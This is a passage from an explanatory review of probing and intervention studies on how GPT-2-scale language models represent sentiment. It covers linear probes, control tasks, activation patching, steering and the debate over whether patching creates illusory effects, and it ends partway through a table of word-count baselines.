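# Sentiment and truth representations in GPT-2-scale language models: what probing studies have found

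## What does a probe measure in a model like GPT-2?

A language model such as GPT-2 turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them step by step, and uses the result to predict the next word. Researchers can record the numbers at any step. A probe is a small classifier trained on these recordings to predict a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a review is favourable or whether a statement is true. If the classifier succeeds on text outside its training set, the recorded numbers carry some information about that property. Researchers have long disagreed about whether its success shows anything more.

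Probing became popular in language research between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of the information that models contain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding information in a model. This caution is important for studies of sentiment (positive or negative) and truth (true or false) in small transformers. The transformer is the network design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. "GPT-2-scale" refers to transformer language models with about 0.1 to 3 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

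### The GPT-2 family

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 as four models of the same design. OpenAI trained all four to predict the next piece of text in WebText, a dataset of about 40 gigabytes taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. WebText excludes Wikipedia because many test datasets draw on it.

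| Model | Layers | Numbers per token vector | Parameters in the 2019 paper | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 117M | 124M |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 345M | 355M |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 762M | 774M |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542M | about 1.5B |

Papers give the size of the smallest GPT-2 model as 85M, 117M or 124M parameters, but all three figures refer to the same network. The 117M figure was a counting error that OpenAI later corrected. The full count is 124M, as listed on the model card at Hugging Face, which hosts the model. The 85M figure leaves out the embeddings, which are the lookup tables that turn words and positions into vectors. GPT-2 small has 50,257 vocabulary entries and 1,024 positions, each with a vector of 768 numbers, so the embeddings account for about 39 million of the 124 million parameters. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*,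 a documentation page for a software library common in this research, explains that embeddings are left out because work on how models scale found the count without them more meaningful.

The other family that matters at this scale is Pythia. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on public data in a fixed order. Pythia-160M has the same width as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings in both. Its total parameter count is higher mainly because Pythia has separate embedding tables for input and output, while GPT-2 uses one table for both. Pythia-1.4B (24 layers, width 2,048) and Pythia-2.8B (32 layers, width 2,560) still count as GPT-2-scale.

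Researchers still use these models, though far stronger ones exist, partly because they are practical to work with. The weights are public, GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary processor, and other people's results are easy to repeat. Researchers have also built shared tools for it. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page offers sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable parts) from OpenAI, Apollo Research and others. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, the units that move information between words, in each of its 12 layers, and the total of 144 is small enough to test one by one. Pythia is useful for studying how a model changes during training, because Biderman and colleagues published 154 training snapshots of each model, compared with one for GPT-2. The drawback is that these models are weak. *Model Selection Guide*, an online tutorial on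 interpretability, lists limited factual knowledge among GPT-2's drawbacks, which is a more serious handicap for studying truth than for studying sentiment.

### From a sentence to a vector

GPT-2 first splits a sentence such as "This movie was great." into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from its fixed vocabulary. The four words and the full stop make five tokens. In GPT-2 small, the embedding table supplies 768 numbers for each token. The model has another 768 numbers for each position, and it adds the two sets element by element. At this point the vector for "great" is the same in every sentence where "great" is the fourth token.

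Twelve layers follow, and each has two parts. The attention part computes, for each token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. This is how the vector at "great" can come to reflect the word "movie". Nothing flows backwards, so "great" never receives anything from the full stop, while the full stop can receive something from every word. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately, with no exchange between tokens. Both parts *add* their output to the vector already there. (Pythia runs the two parts side by side, which changes the order of the additions but not the principle.)

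The running total for a token is its residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write it out as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward parts up to a given layer:

h = embedding + (attention outputs so far) + (feed-forward outputs so far)

After the last layer, GPT-2 compares the final vector at each token with every entry in the vocabulary to produce a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The values of an internal vector on a particular text are called its activations. A probing study typically records the vector h at one token, often the last, after one chosen layer, for each of several hundred or several thousand labelled texts.

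### The linear probe

Most of the work on sentiment and truth uses linear probes, which multiply each number in h by a weight and add up the results. Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights:

p(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight per number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones. The weights w also define a direction in activation space, and w·h measures how far h lies along it.

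The mean difference gets a direction without any training. It takes the average vector of each class and subtracts:

d = (average of h over positive texts) − (average of h over negative texts)

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used both methods, among others, to look for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Suppose each state has only two dimensions. Two positive texts give the states (2,1) and (3,1), and two negative texts give (0,1) and (1,1). The class averages are (2.5,1) and (0.5,1), so the mean difference is (2,0). Projecting the states onto it gives scores of 4 and 6 for the positive texts and 0 and 2 for the negative ones. The threshold is 3, halfway between the scores of the class averages. A new text with the state (2,4) scores 2×2 + 0×4 = 4, so the probe classes it as positive. The probe gives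 the second number no weight, even though 4 is far outside the training examples. All four training texts had a 1 there, so they gave no evidence about whether that number matters. Similarly, when all the sentences in a real dataset share a template, they give no evidence about features that the template holds constant.

Logistic regression and the mean difference can give different directions. For example, the first number in h might hold sentiment plus a disturbance such as text length, while the second holds the disturbance alone. If length is on average the same in both classes, the mean difference gives no weight to the second number. A trained probe will tend to subtract the second number from the first, since this cancels the disturbance and separates the classes better. The best direction for *detecting* a property can therefore include components unrelated to the property. Sadeghi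 and Becker compared a range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, much larger than GPT-2, and found that the direction that detected a concept best was not the one that changed the model's behaviour most effectively.

### Scoring it

Accuracy, the share of texts that a probe classifies correctly, depends on the decision threshold and on the proportion of each class in the test set. If 80 of 100 test statements are true, a classifier that labels every statement "true" is 80% accurate. A reported accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without this majority-class baseline.

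The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC) avoids both problems. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect separation. In the worked example, every positive text outscores every negative one, so the AUC is 1. If a third negative text with a score of 5 were added, five of the six positive–negative pairs would be in the right order, and the AUC would fall to 0.83. The classifier that always answers "true" gives every text the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 regardless of the proportion of positive and negative texts.

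Neither measure is very informative on the texts used to train the probe. A linear classifier with 768 weights and a constant can fit any assignment of two labels to almost any set of 769 points. A probe on GPT-2 small could therefore score perfectly on 500 training sentences even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. For this reason, researchers score the probe on data held out from training.

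How researchers split the data also matters. If "wonderful" occurs in both the training and test sets, a probe that has only memorised which words go with which label will still score well. Choosing the best of 48 layers by its test score also inflates the result, so researchers should choose the layer using separate data. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, picked their steering direction on one held-out set and measured its effect on another.

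### Present, computed, used

A probe's high score on held-out text can be evidence for three separate claims: the activations contain the information, the model computed it from the sentence, and the model uses it to produce its output. Papers can easily conflate these claims, but each needs its own test.

A probe is itself a learner, so its success may depend partly on what it learns and partly on the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much each contributes in part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar can't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

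Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a non-transformer language model that predates GPT-2, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising words. This is a major reason to prefer linear probes, though they also memorise quite well, as the 71.2% on random tags shows.

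*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this method. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective probe. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a probe learns random labels without using the representation. That assumption seems doubtful, because the representation contains word identity, which determines the random tag. Selectivity is better treated as a warning about one particular shortcut than as a measure of how much the model encodes.

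The shortcut also differs from task to task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might have exploited a vector's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control gave all vectors at the same position the same random label. The natural counterpart is a random label for each adjective in a dataset of film reviews, or for each city in a dataset of statements about cities.

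Researchers can check whether the model computed a feature from the sentence by comparing a probe on a later layer with a probe on the embedding layer, before any attention or feed-forward part has run. If a probe on the embedding of "great" does as well as one on the same token eight layers later, the layers in between added nothing that improved the probe's accuracy. The model learned the information during training and stored it in the embedding table, rather than working it out from the sentence.

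The choice of token can make this baseline too easy to beat. At the full stop, the embedding differs between sentences only by position, so a probe on it should score near chance if sentence length doesn't predict the label. A probe on a later layer will almost certainly do better, but that may be only because attention has copied information about a word like "great" to the full stop. A fairer baseline is a probe on the average embedding of all the words in the sentence, or a classifier trained on the words alone.

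An untrained network is also a useful baseline. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through a network with random weights and found that a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. Selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that probes on the trained layer relied less on word identity. Even a clear gain over all these baselines doesn't settle what the probe measures, because a model can combine words according to how often they occur together without representing the sentence's meaning.

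A probe's score, however high, cannot establish whether the model uses the property. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a probe can succeed when the model does not use the property and fail when it does. The model may carry information that no later layer uses, or it may store information it does use in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

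### Interventions

Researchers make such changes in three main ways. The worked example again shows the arithmetic, with the direction scaled to the unit vector (1,0).

*Activation patching* runs the model on two matched texts, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If the prediction shifts towards that of the source text, the copied part matters for the prediction. Directional patching copies only the component along one direction. For example, if that direction is the first axis, patching the state (0,1) from the state (2,4) gives (2,1).

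*Ablation* removes a component or a direction to see what the model loses without it. Zero-ablation sets its value to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. The choice can matter. For example, zero-ablating the direction in the positive state (2,4) gives (0,4), which the probe would class as negative. Using the average over the four training states instead gives (1.5,4), which is exactly on the threshold.

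*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. For example, adding twice the direction (1,0) to the activation (0,1) gives (2,1). If the direction has the effect the researchers suppose, the text should change accordingly. A large enough multiple pushes the activations to values that no ordinary text produces. Tigges and colleagues were therefore wary of steering, and their confidence in it came partly from patching results.

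## Do GPT-2 and Pythia represent sentiment as a single direction?

The idea that a language model might represent sentiment in one place predates GPT-2. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. One of its 4,096 units, which researchers came to call the "sentiment neuron", took clearly different values on favourable and unfavourable text. On a standard set of film reviews, a classifier that used only this unit was about 92% accurate, nearly as good as one that used all 4,096. Fixing the unit's value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews, depending on the value.

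Tigges and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia and concluded that a single direction in each model's activation space captures most of the sentiment information, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. A single unit is one axis of this space, but a direction can combine many axes. The axes have no special role in a transformer's residual stream, because each attention and feed-forward layer can write along any combination of them. The sentiment direction could therefore involve all 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small.

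### A template for film reviews

The main dataset, ToyMovieReview, uses one template with two gaps: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb always agree in sentiment. There are 85 adjectives, 55 for finding directions and 30 for testing them. Of the eight verbs, five are positive ("enjoyed", "loved", "liked", "appreciated" and "admired") and three are negative ("hated", "disliked" and "despised").

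The template ends where the next word should be a verdict. Tigges and colleagues measured the model's verdict by the logit difference, which is the average logit of five positive words (such as "great" and "perfect") minus the average logit of five negative ones (such as "terrible" and "awful"). All ten words are also among the 55 training adjectives.

The researchers looked for a direction in the residual stream at the adjective. Every review starts with the same five words, and the later verb cannot affect GPT-2's activations at the adjective, so each adjective gives exactly one vector per layer. A direction in GPT-2 small is therefore found from only 55 vectors. A linear classifier can fit almost any labels to so few vectors, so evidence that the direction represents sentiment has to come from other words, other texts and interventions.

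The test adjectives are harder than the training ones. Nearly all the training adjectives are clearly positive or negative, such as "superb" and "dreadful". The test set includes "modern", "strong" and "crisp" as positive adjectives and "ancient", "flat" and "noisy" as negative ones, although their sentiment depends on context.

The researchers also built ToyMoodStory, in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict whether one of the two feels "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this task. For natural text, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase.

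### Five ways to find a direction

Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find a sentiment direction for each layer. Two of the methods, mean difference and logistic regression, use the sentiment labels directly.

K-means and principal component analysis (PCA) use no labels. K-means divides the vectors into two clusters so that each vector is close to the centre of its own cluster, and the direction runs from one centre to the other. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most. Both methods find sentiment largely because of the template. The reviews are identical up to the adjective, and nearly all the adjectives express a strong opinion, so sentiment is the most obvious way the vectors could differ.

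Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023, starts from the model's output instead. It takes a direction θ of length 1 and patches the component along θ from a review of the opposite sentiment:

h′ = h + [(h_source − h)·θ] θ

DAS then measures how far the logit difference shifts towards its value for the source review, and uses gradient descent to adjust θ to increase that shift. It is the only one of the five methods that takes the model's output into account.

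Tigges and colleagues compared the five directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the similarities ranged from 0.726 (DAS and K-means) to 0.991 (logistic regression and mean difference). The five directions' similarity to a random direction was between 0.005 and 0.024. The researchers interpreted the five as noisy approximations of one direction.

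That reading fits GPT-2 small fairly well, though a cosine of 0.726 still corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees. It fits some other models less well. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the version of the study published at the BlackboxNLP workshop, added several models from other families:

| Model (first layer) | Least similar pair | Most similar pair |
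|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.726 (DAS, K-means) | 0.991 (logistic regression, mean difference) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.697 (DAS, PCA) | 0.999 (logistic regression, mean difference) |
| Qwen-1.8B (no PCA) | 0.585 (DAS, K-means) | 1.000 (logistic regression, mean difference) |
| Gemma-2B (no PCA) | 0.458 (K-means, logistic regression) | 0.849 (K-means, mean difference) |
| StableLM-3B | 0.295 (DAS, K-means) | 0.999 (logistic regression, mean difference) |

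In StableLM-3B, DAS and K-means give directions about 73 degrees apart. That is much closer than two random directions would be in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is hard to call them the same direction. All the methods also used the same few dozen adjectives, so their agreement shows that the vectors for those adjectives differ mainly in one way, not that the model has only one direction for sentiment in general.

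Tigges and colleagues suspect that the sentiment direction could split into more specific kinds of sentiment, and that they may have found only what several sentiment tasks have in common. They also found a direction that separates emotionally charged words from neutral ones. If x is this direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment. The same plane in activation space can therefore be described as one two-ended sentiment direction plus a direction for emotional charge, or as separate directions for positive and negative sentiment. The data give no reason to prefer either description, so calling sentiment "a single direction" is partly a choice of coordinates. The phrase also means one direction per layer, since the researchers found a new one for each.

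### Testing the direction on other words

The simplest test applies a direction to words that weren't used to find it. Tigges and colleagues did this with a direction that K-means found from adjectives. In GPT-2 small, it classified held-out adjectives perfectly from the embeddings up to layer 9. It classified 83.3% of the verbs correctly at the embeddings and all of them from layer 1 to layer 11. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests each test set had only about a dozen items.

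The adjective direction worked less well on adverbs. The researchers applied it at the adverb in sentences of the form "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination". Accuracy was at chance (50%) at the embeddings, reached 57.9% in layer 5, peaked at 84.2% in layer 6, and fell to 71.1% in layer 7. In GPT-2 medium, it stayed at or slightly below 50% through layer 5 and reached 94.7% in layer 11. The adjective direction thus carries over to verbs very early in the network, but to adverbs only in some of the middle layers.

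A larger test used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The researchers projected tokens from the first layer of GPT-2 small onto each direction, which gave every token a sentiment score. They divided the range of scores into 20 equal-width bins, sampled 20 tokens from each, and asked GPT-4 to label each token positive, neutral or negative, given about 20 tokens of context. High-scoring tokens were mostly positive, low-scoring ones mostly negative, and those in the wide middle range mostly neutral.

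Among the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores, the direction found by logistic regression agreed with GPT-4's labels 89% of the time, compared with 86% for DAS, 81% for PCA, 80% for the mean difference and 78% for K-means. These are good results for directions based on 55 film adjectives, especially as the authors' examples of interpretable scores include medical terms and politicians' names. But they cover only about one token in 500, at the extremes where the directions should work best. The authors treated GPT-4's labels as correct and describe their own check of them as cursory.

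The accuracies also changed between versions. In the 2024 version, Tigges and colleagues report 90.5% for logistic regression on GPT-2 small, 86.4% for K-means, 85.0% for the mean difference, 82.2% for PCA and 80.8% for DAS. K-means moved from last place to second and DAS from second place to last, so the ranking of the methods on this test is not reliable. The 2024 version gives the same five figures for Pythia-2.8b. Two models are very unlikely to match to the decimal on all five, so one set is probably a copying error.

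The test supports a claim about individual words. After one layer, a token's vector still depends mostly on which word it is, and the direction sorts words by their favourable or unfavourable associations. The test provides little evidence about whether the same direction reflects the opinion a whole sentence expresses. The paper's evidence on that point includes changes in the scores of negated words in later layers.

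### Patching the direction

Tigges and colleagues used directional patching in Pythia-1.4b to test whether sentiment scores affect the output. They paired positive and negative reviews that contained held-out adjectives, and patched one direction in one layer at a time. They repeated the test with phrases from the Treebank, using directions they had found on the toy reviews. The table gives the result for the best layer.

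| Direction | Toy reviews: change in logit difference | Toy reviews: outputs flipped | Treebank: change in logit difference | Treebank: outputs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
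| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A change of 100% means the logit difference keeps its size and reverses its sign. An output counts as flipped when the sign reverses, however small the new difference is.

The toy results show that these directions affect whether the model's output is positive or negative, but the size of the effect is less certain. The flip rates are all consistent with a test set of 22 examples. If so, one example would account for the difference between 81.8% and 86.4%. Choosing the best layer by its test result also inflates the figures somewhat.

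The random direction is a weak control because patching along it hardly changes the activations. Pythia-1.4b's activation vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction captures on average 1/2,048 of the squared difference between two activations. A stricter control would use an unrelated direction that changes the activations as much as the sentiment direction does.

### Why the effect shrinks on real reviews

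Patching along the DAS direction flips every toy output but only about half of the Treebank outputs, and the figure for logistic regression falls from 86.4% to 16.8%. Much of this drop probably occurs because the toy reviews share a template. The sentiment words in a pair of toy reviews occupy the same two positions, so the patch replaces the value at "incredible" with the value at "horrible". Treebank phrases rarely line up this way. If one phrase has its positive word second and the other has its negative word fifth, patching gives the positive word the value of whatever neutral word is second in the other phrase, and writes the negative value onto an unrelated word. Tigges and colleagues paired phrases with the same number of tokens to reduce this problem, but the sentiment words can still be in different positions. The Treebank figures may therefore understate how much the direction matters.

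The task also changes from continuing the toy reviews with words like "great" and "terrible" to continuing "Review Sentiment:" with "Positive" or "Negative". Any part of a direction that is specific to the original ten answer words would be less useful here.

The 53.5% flip rate on the Treebank applies only to phrases that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly. Tigges and colleagues removed the other 17%, which left 460 pairs. This filter is reasonable because a flip is easiest to interpret when the model starts from the right answer. But the excluded phrases probably include much of the irony and mixed judgement in the data, where a direction based on single adjectives would be least useful. They probably also include borderline cases, which are the easiest to flip, so the filter's net effect on the flip rate is unclear.

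Part of DAS's lead over the other methods has a different cause. DAS was trained on the change in the logit difference after patching, with this template and these answer words, and the toy test measures the same change on new adjectives. This built-in advantage can't explain the whole lead, because DAS also flipped about three times as many Treebank outputs as logistic regression, on texts and answer words not used in its training.

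DAS can also search for a plane or a three-dimensional space instead of a single direction. On the Treebank, the flip rate fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three, while the change in logit difference on the toy reviews stayed at about 110%. The paper presents this as support for a single common direction. Overfitting is an equally good explanation, since each extra dimension adds 2,048 adjustable numbers while the training set stays the same size.

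The closest comparison for GPT-2 small comes from patching the attention heads that handle the toy task, at the adjective and the verb. Copying only the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of outputs and reduced the logit difference by 54.8% on average, while copying everything flipped 97% and reduced it by 75%. One direction thus accounts for more than half of the effect, but a substantial part lies outside it.

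### What changed in the 2024 version

The patching figures are identical in the two versions, but Tigges and colleagues moved the mean difference and PCA to the appendix, made Pythia-2.8b the main model, and added tests on Gemma, Qwen and StableLM. These additions strengthen the case for slightly larger models but leave the evidence for GPT-2 small largely unchanged.

The main new experiment used full-length film reviews from IMDB. The researchers selected 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, then ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, where chance is 50%. On Treebank reviews, the same ablation had lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 62%, while ablating random directions had lowered it by less than 1%. The 2023 preprint reports the drop to 62% as a loss of 76% of above-chance accuracy, since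 it is 38 of the 50 points between chance and a perfect score.

These are large effects for one direction per layer, but they depend on DAS, which has drawn the most serious objection.

### Could patching create the effect?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can change a model's output as if it had changed a feature, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the feature. The patch can do this by activating a dormant pathway, a part of the model that can affect the output but is inactive on ordinary text.

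A two-number example shows how. Suppose the first number in a state is 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, but no later layer uses it. The second number is 0 on all ordinary text, but later layers would turn a positive value into a favourable verdict. Neither number explains how the model judges sentiment. Now suppose we patch along the direction θ = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes, replacing the negative state's component with the positive state's. The positive state (1,0) minus the negative state (−1,0) is (2,0), whose component along θ is (1,1). Adding this to the negative state gives (0,1). The second number is now 1, so the verdict becomes favourable. The patch has used the sentiment information in the first number, which has no effect on the verdict, to change the second, which normally carries no information.

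DAS is vulnerable to this because it searches for whatever direction changes the output most, and in the example it would choose one like θ. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and recalling facts. They also describe a case where DAS works, in which earlier research had already established where in the model the relevant feature is located.

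Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions. Nanda and Geiger, who are on opposite sides of this dispute, both co-wrote the sentiment study.

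If Makelov and colleagues are right, the DAS result in Pythia-1.4b shows that one direction can control the verdict, but not that the model normally carries sentiment along it. The average change of 109.8% on toy reviews is consistent with this concern, because it is slightly more than a full reversal. The ablation results don't resolve it, because ablation can also activate the dormant pathway. In the example above, ablating θ sets its component to the average of the two states, which is zero. This changes the positive state (1,0) to (0.5,−0.5), making the second number negative.

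If Wu and colleagues are right, a dormant component in a direction doesn't by itself discredit the explanation, and the better test is whether the direction works on data unlike its training set. By that test, the 53.5% flip rate on the Treebank counts in the direction's favour. But the result is incomplete, and a dormant pathway that leads to favourable verdicts in general might also work on new text.

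Using the mean difference avoids much of the dispute. A number that stays the same on all ordinary text has the same average in both classes, so the mean difference gives it no weight. In the example, the mean difference lies along the first axis, and patching along it correctly leaves the verdict unchanged. In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the mean difference flipped 81.8% of toy outputs and 17.4% of Treebank outputs. These figures are lower than those from DAS, but they are safer evidence that the model uses sentiment information along a direction. The higher DAS figures might come from a better estimate of that direction, a dormant pathway or both.

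Researchers could separate these explanations by splitting the DAS direction into the part along the mean difference and the remainder, then patching each part separately. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the DAS and mean-difference directions have a cosine similarity of 0.869, so about a quarter of the DAS direction's squared length lies in the remainder. Neither version of the sentiment study includes this test.

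### Steering GPT-2

Steering is the other way to check whether a direction affects the output. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the start of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction to its first layer. GPT-4 labelled the continuations, which became gradually more negative and were extremely negative at a multiple of −17, but stayed largely coherent.

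This result comes from a single prompt, and GPT-2's design may partly explain it. The model uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so a vector that points from negative words to positive ones may directly change those words' scores, whether or not any later layer uses it to represent sentiment. Patching at the adjective and verb avoids this problem because the information must reach the end of the prompt before it can affect the next word.

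In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models, including the 124M-parameter GPT-2, with vectors for emotions such as calm, hostility and desperation. For models without instruction training, such as GPT-2, Jeong averaged the middle-layer activations at the last token of three emotional passages, subtracted the average for neutral passages and scaled the result to length 1. During generation, he added the vector at every layer, in proportion to the size of the residual stream.

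The clearest result for GPT-2 comes from steering an aggressive prompt towards calm. When the steering strength increased from 0.01 to 0.02, a separate emotion classifier's probability of anger in the generated text fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its probability of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. The text remained fairly fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, rose from 29.8 at the weakest setting (0.005) to 52.1 at the strongest (0.05). The same increase in strength multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B's text by 125.

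The abrupt drop from 0.945 to 0.041 compares only two texts, so it doesn't give the average effect of steering on GPT-2. GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token in this experiment, which means each steering strength produced exactly one text. A small change in strength can change one early word and, as a result, the rest of the text. Across all models, the classifier detected a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 scenarios.

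Jeong also measured how far steering raised the activations' projection onto the added vector. For GPT-2 the increase was 56 for calm, 67 for hostile and 88 for desperate. An increase of this kind is expected by construction. If v has length 1, then

(h + a·v)·v = h·v + a

The projection rises by a at the point of addition for any v, even a random one, so these figures show only that the intervention took place. Evidence that it affected GPT-2's output has to come from the text. Jeong reports no steering with random vectors, so an arbitrary vector of the same size might also have made the aggressive text less angry.

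### What random directions can do

Evidence comes from two other small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) steered both models with a direction that runs from four negative emotions to four positive ones, and with 50 random directions of the same size. They measured the effect on the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative".

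On the two-label version of the Treebank, the emotion-based direction changed this margin by 0.101 in the 0.5B model at the highest strength. The median random direction changed it by 0.042, and the most effective one by 0.219. The emotion-based direction had a smaller effect than the best random one in every setting, on both the Treebank and a set of tweets. It changed the margin by 0.799 after the researchers removed from it the component that dominates the model's activations on neutral text. A plain mean difference between positive and negative texts had the largest effect, at 1.185.

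The result supports using mean differences between positive and negative text, as in the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments. It is less encouraging for emotion vectors like Jeong's, which also come from simple subtraction. However, Qwen's activations may behave differently from GPT-2's.

Khan and colleagues also show that the effect of an ablation depends heavily on how much it removes. Removing the space spanned by the eight emotion directions lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy on tweets by 9.33 points, compared with 0.78 for random spaces with the same number of dimensions. But the emotion space held about six times as much of the activations' squared length as the random spaces did. When the researchers scaled its removal down to match, accuracy fell 2.39 points more than with random removal. On the Treebank, the difference was 0.66 points, which was not statistically significant after correction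 for multiple tests. The Pythia ablations did not match their random controls in this way, so part of the gap between the sentiment direction and random directions may reflect the amount removed.

### Detecting and changing sentiment

The choice of direction also depends on its purpose. In their comparison of probing and steering in larger models, Sadeghi and Becker used directions of this form:

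w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the balance between Σ and I. With a small λ, the formula gives less weight to dimensions in which texts of the same class differ widely, which helps to separate the classes. With a very large λ, w points along the mean difference. The researchers compared steering effects at a fixed level of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text, so that no direction could show a larger effect just by disrupting the model more.

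The best direction for steering sentiment was always closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. An intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

The smaller models show a similar pattern. Logistic regression was the most accurate method for classifying tokens in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia-1.4b the direction it found flipped slightly fewer Treebank outputs than the mean difference and far fewer than DAS. The comparison is loose because it spans two models, but it does mean that a probe's accuracy on sentiment in GPT-2 is a poor guide to how strongly its direction would affect the output.

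## How does GPT-2 get from the sentiment of words to the sentiment of a sentence?

Perhaps GPT-2 judges a review simply by adding up its words. On this account each word w has a fixed score s(w), and a sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores plus a constant b:

S = b + s(w₁) + s(w₂) + … + s(wₙ)

This is called a bag-of-words model because it ignores word order. It would explain many of the results on sentiment directions, which researchers obtained mostly from single adjectives or from reviews whose opinion words are all positive or all negative.

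However, a sum of word scores cannot handle negation. Suppose a model has to rate "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. Then s(not) would have to be negative to lower the score of "good" and positive to raise the score of "bad", which is impossible. A word-counting model can handle these phrases by giving adjacent pairs such as "not bad" their own scores, but it still misses "not at all bad".

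### How far word counts go

The sentiment of most sentences in real reviews doesn't depend on negation, so word counts predict it well. Socher et al. (2013) tested several simple classifiers in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, which introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, trained a linear probe on GPT-2 small's final-layer vector at the end of each sentence.

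| Classifier | Positive or negative | Five grades of sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (naive Bayes) | 81.8% | 41.0% |
| Counts of word pairs (naive Bayes) | 83.1% | 41.9% |
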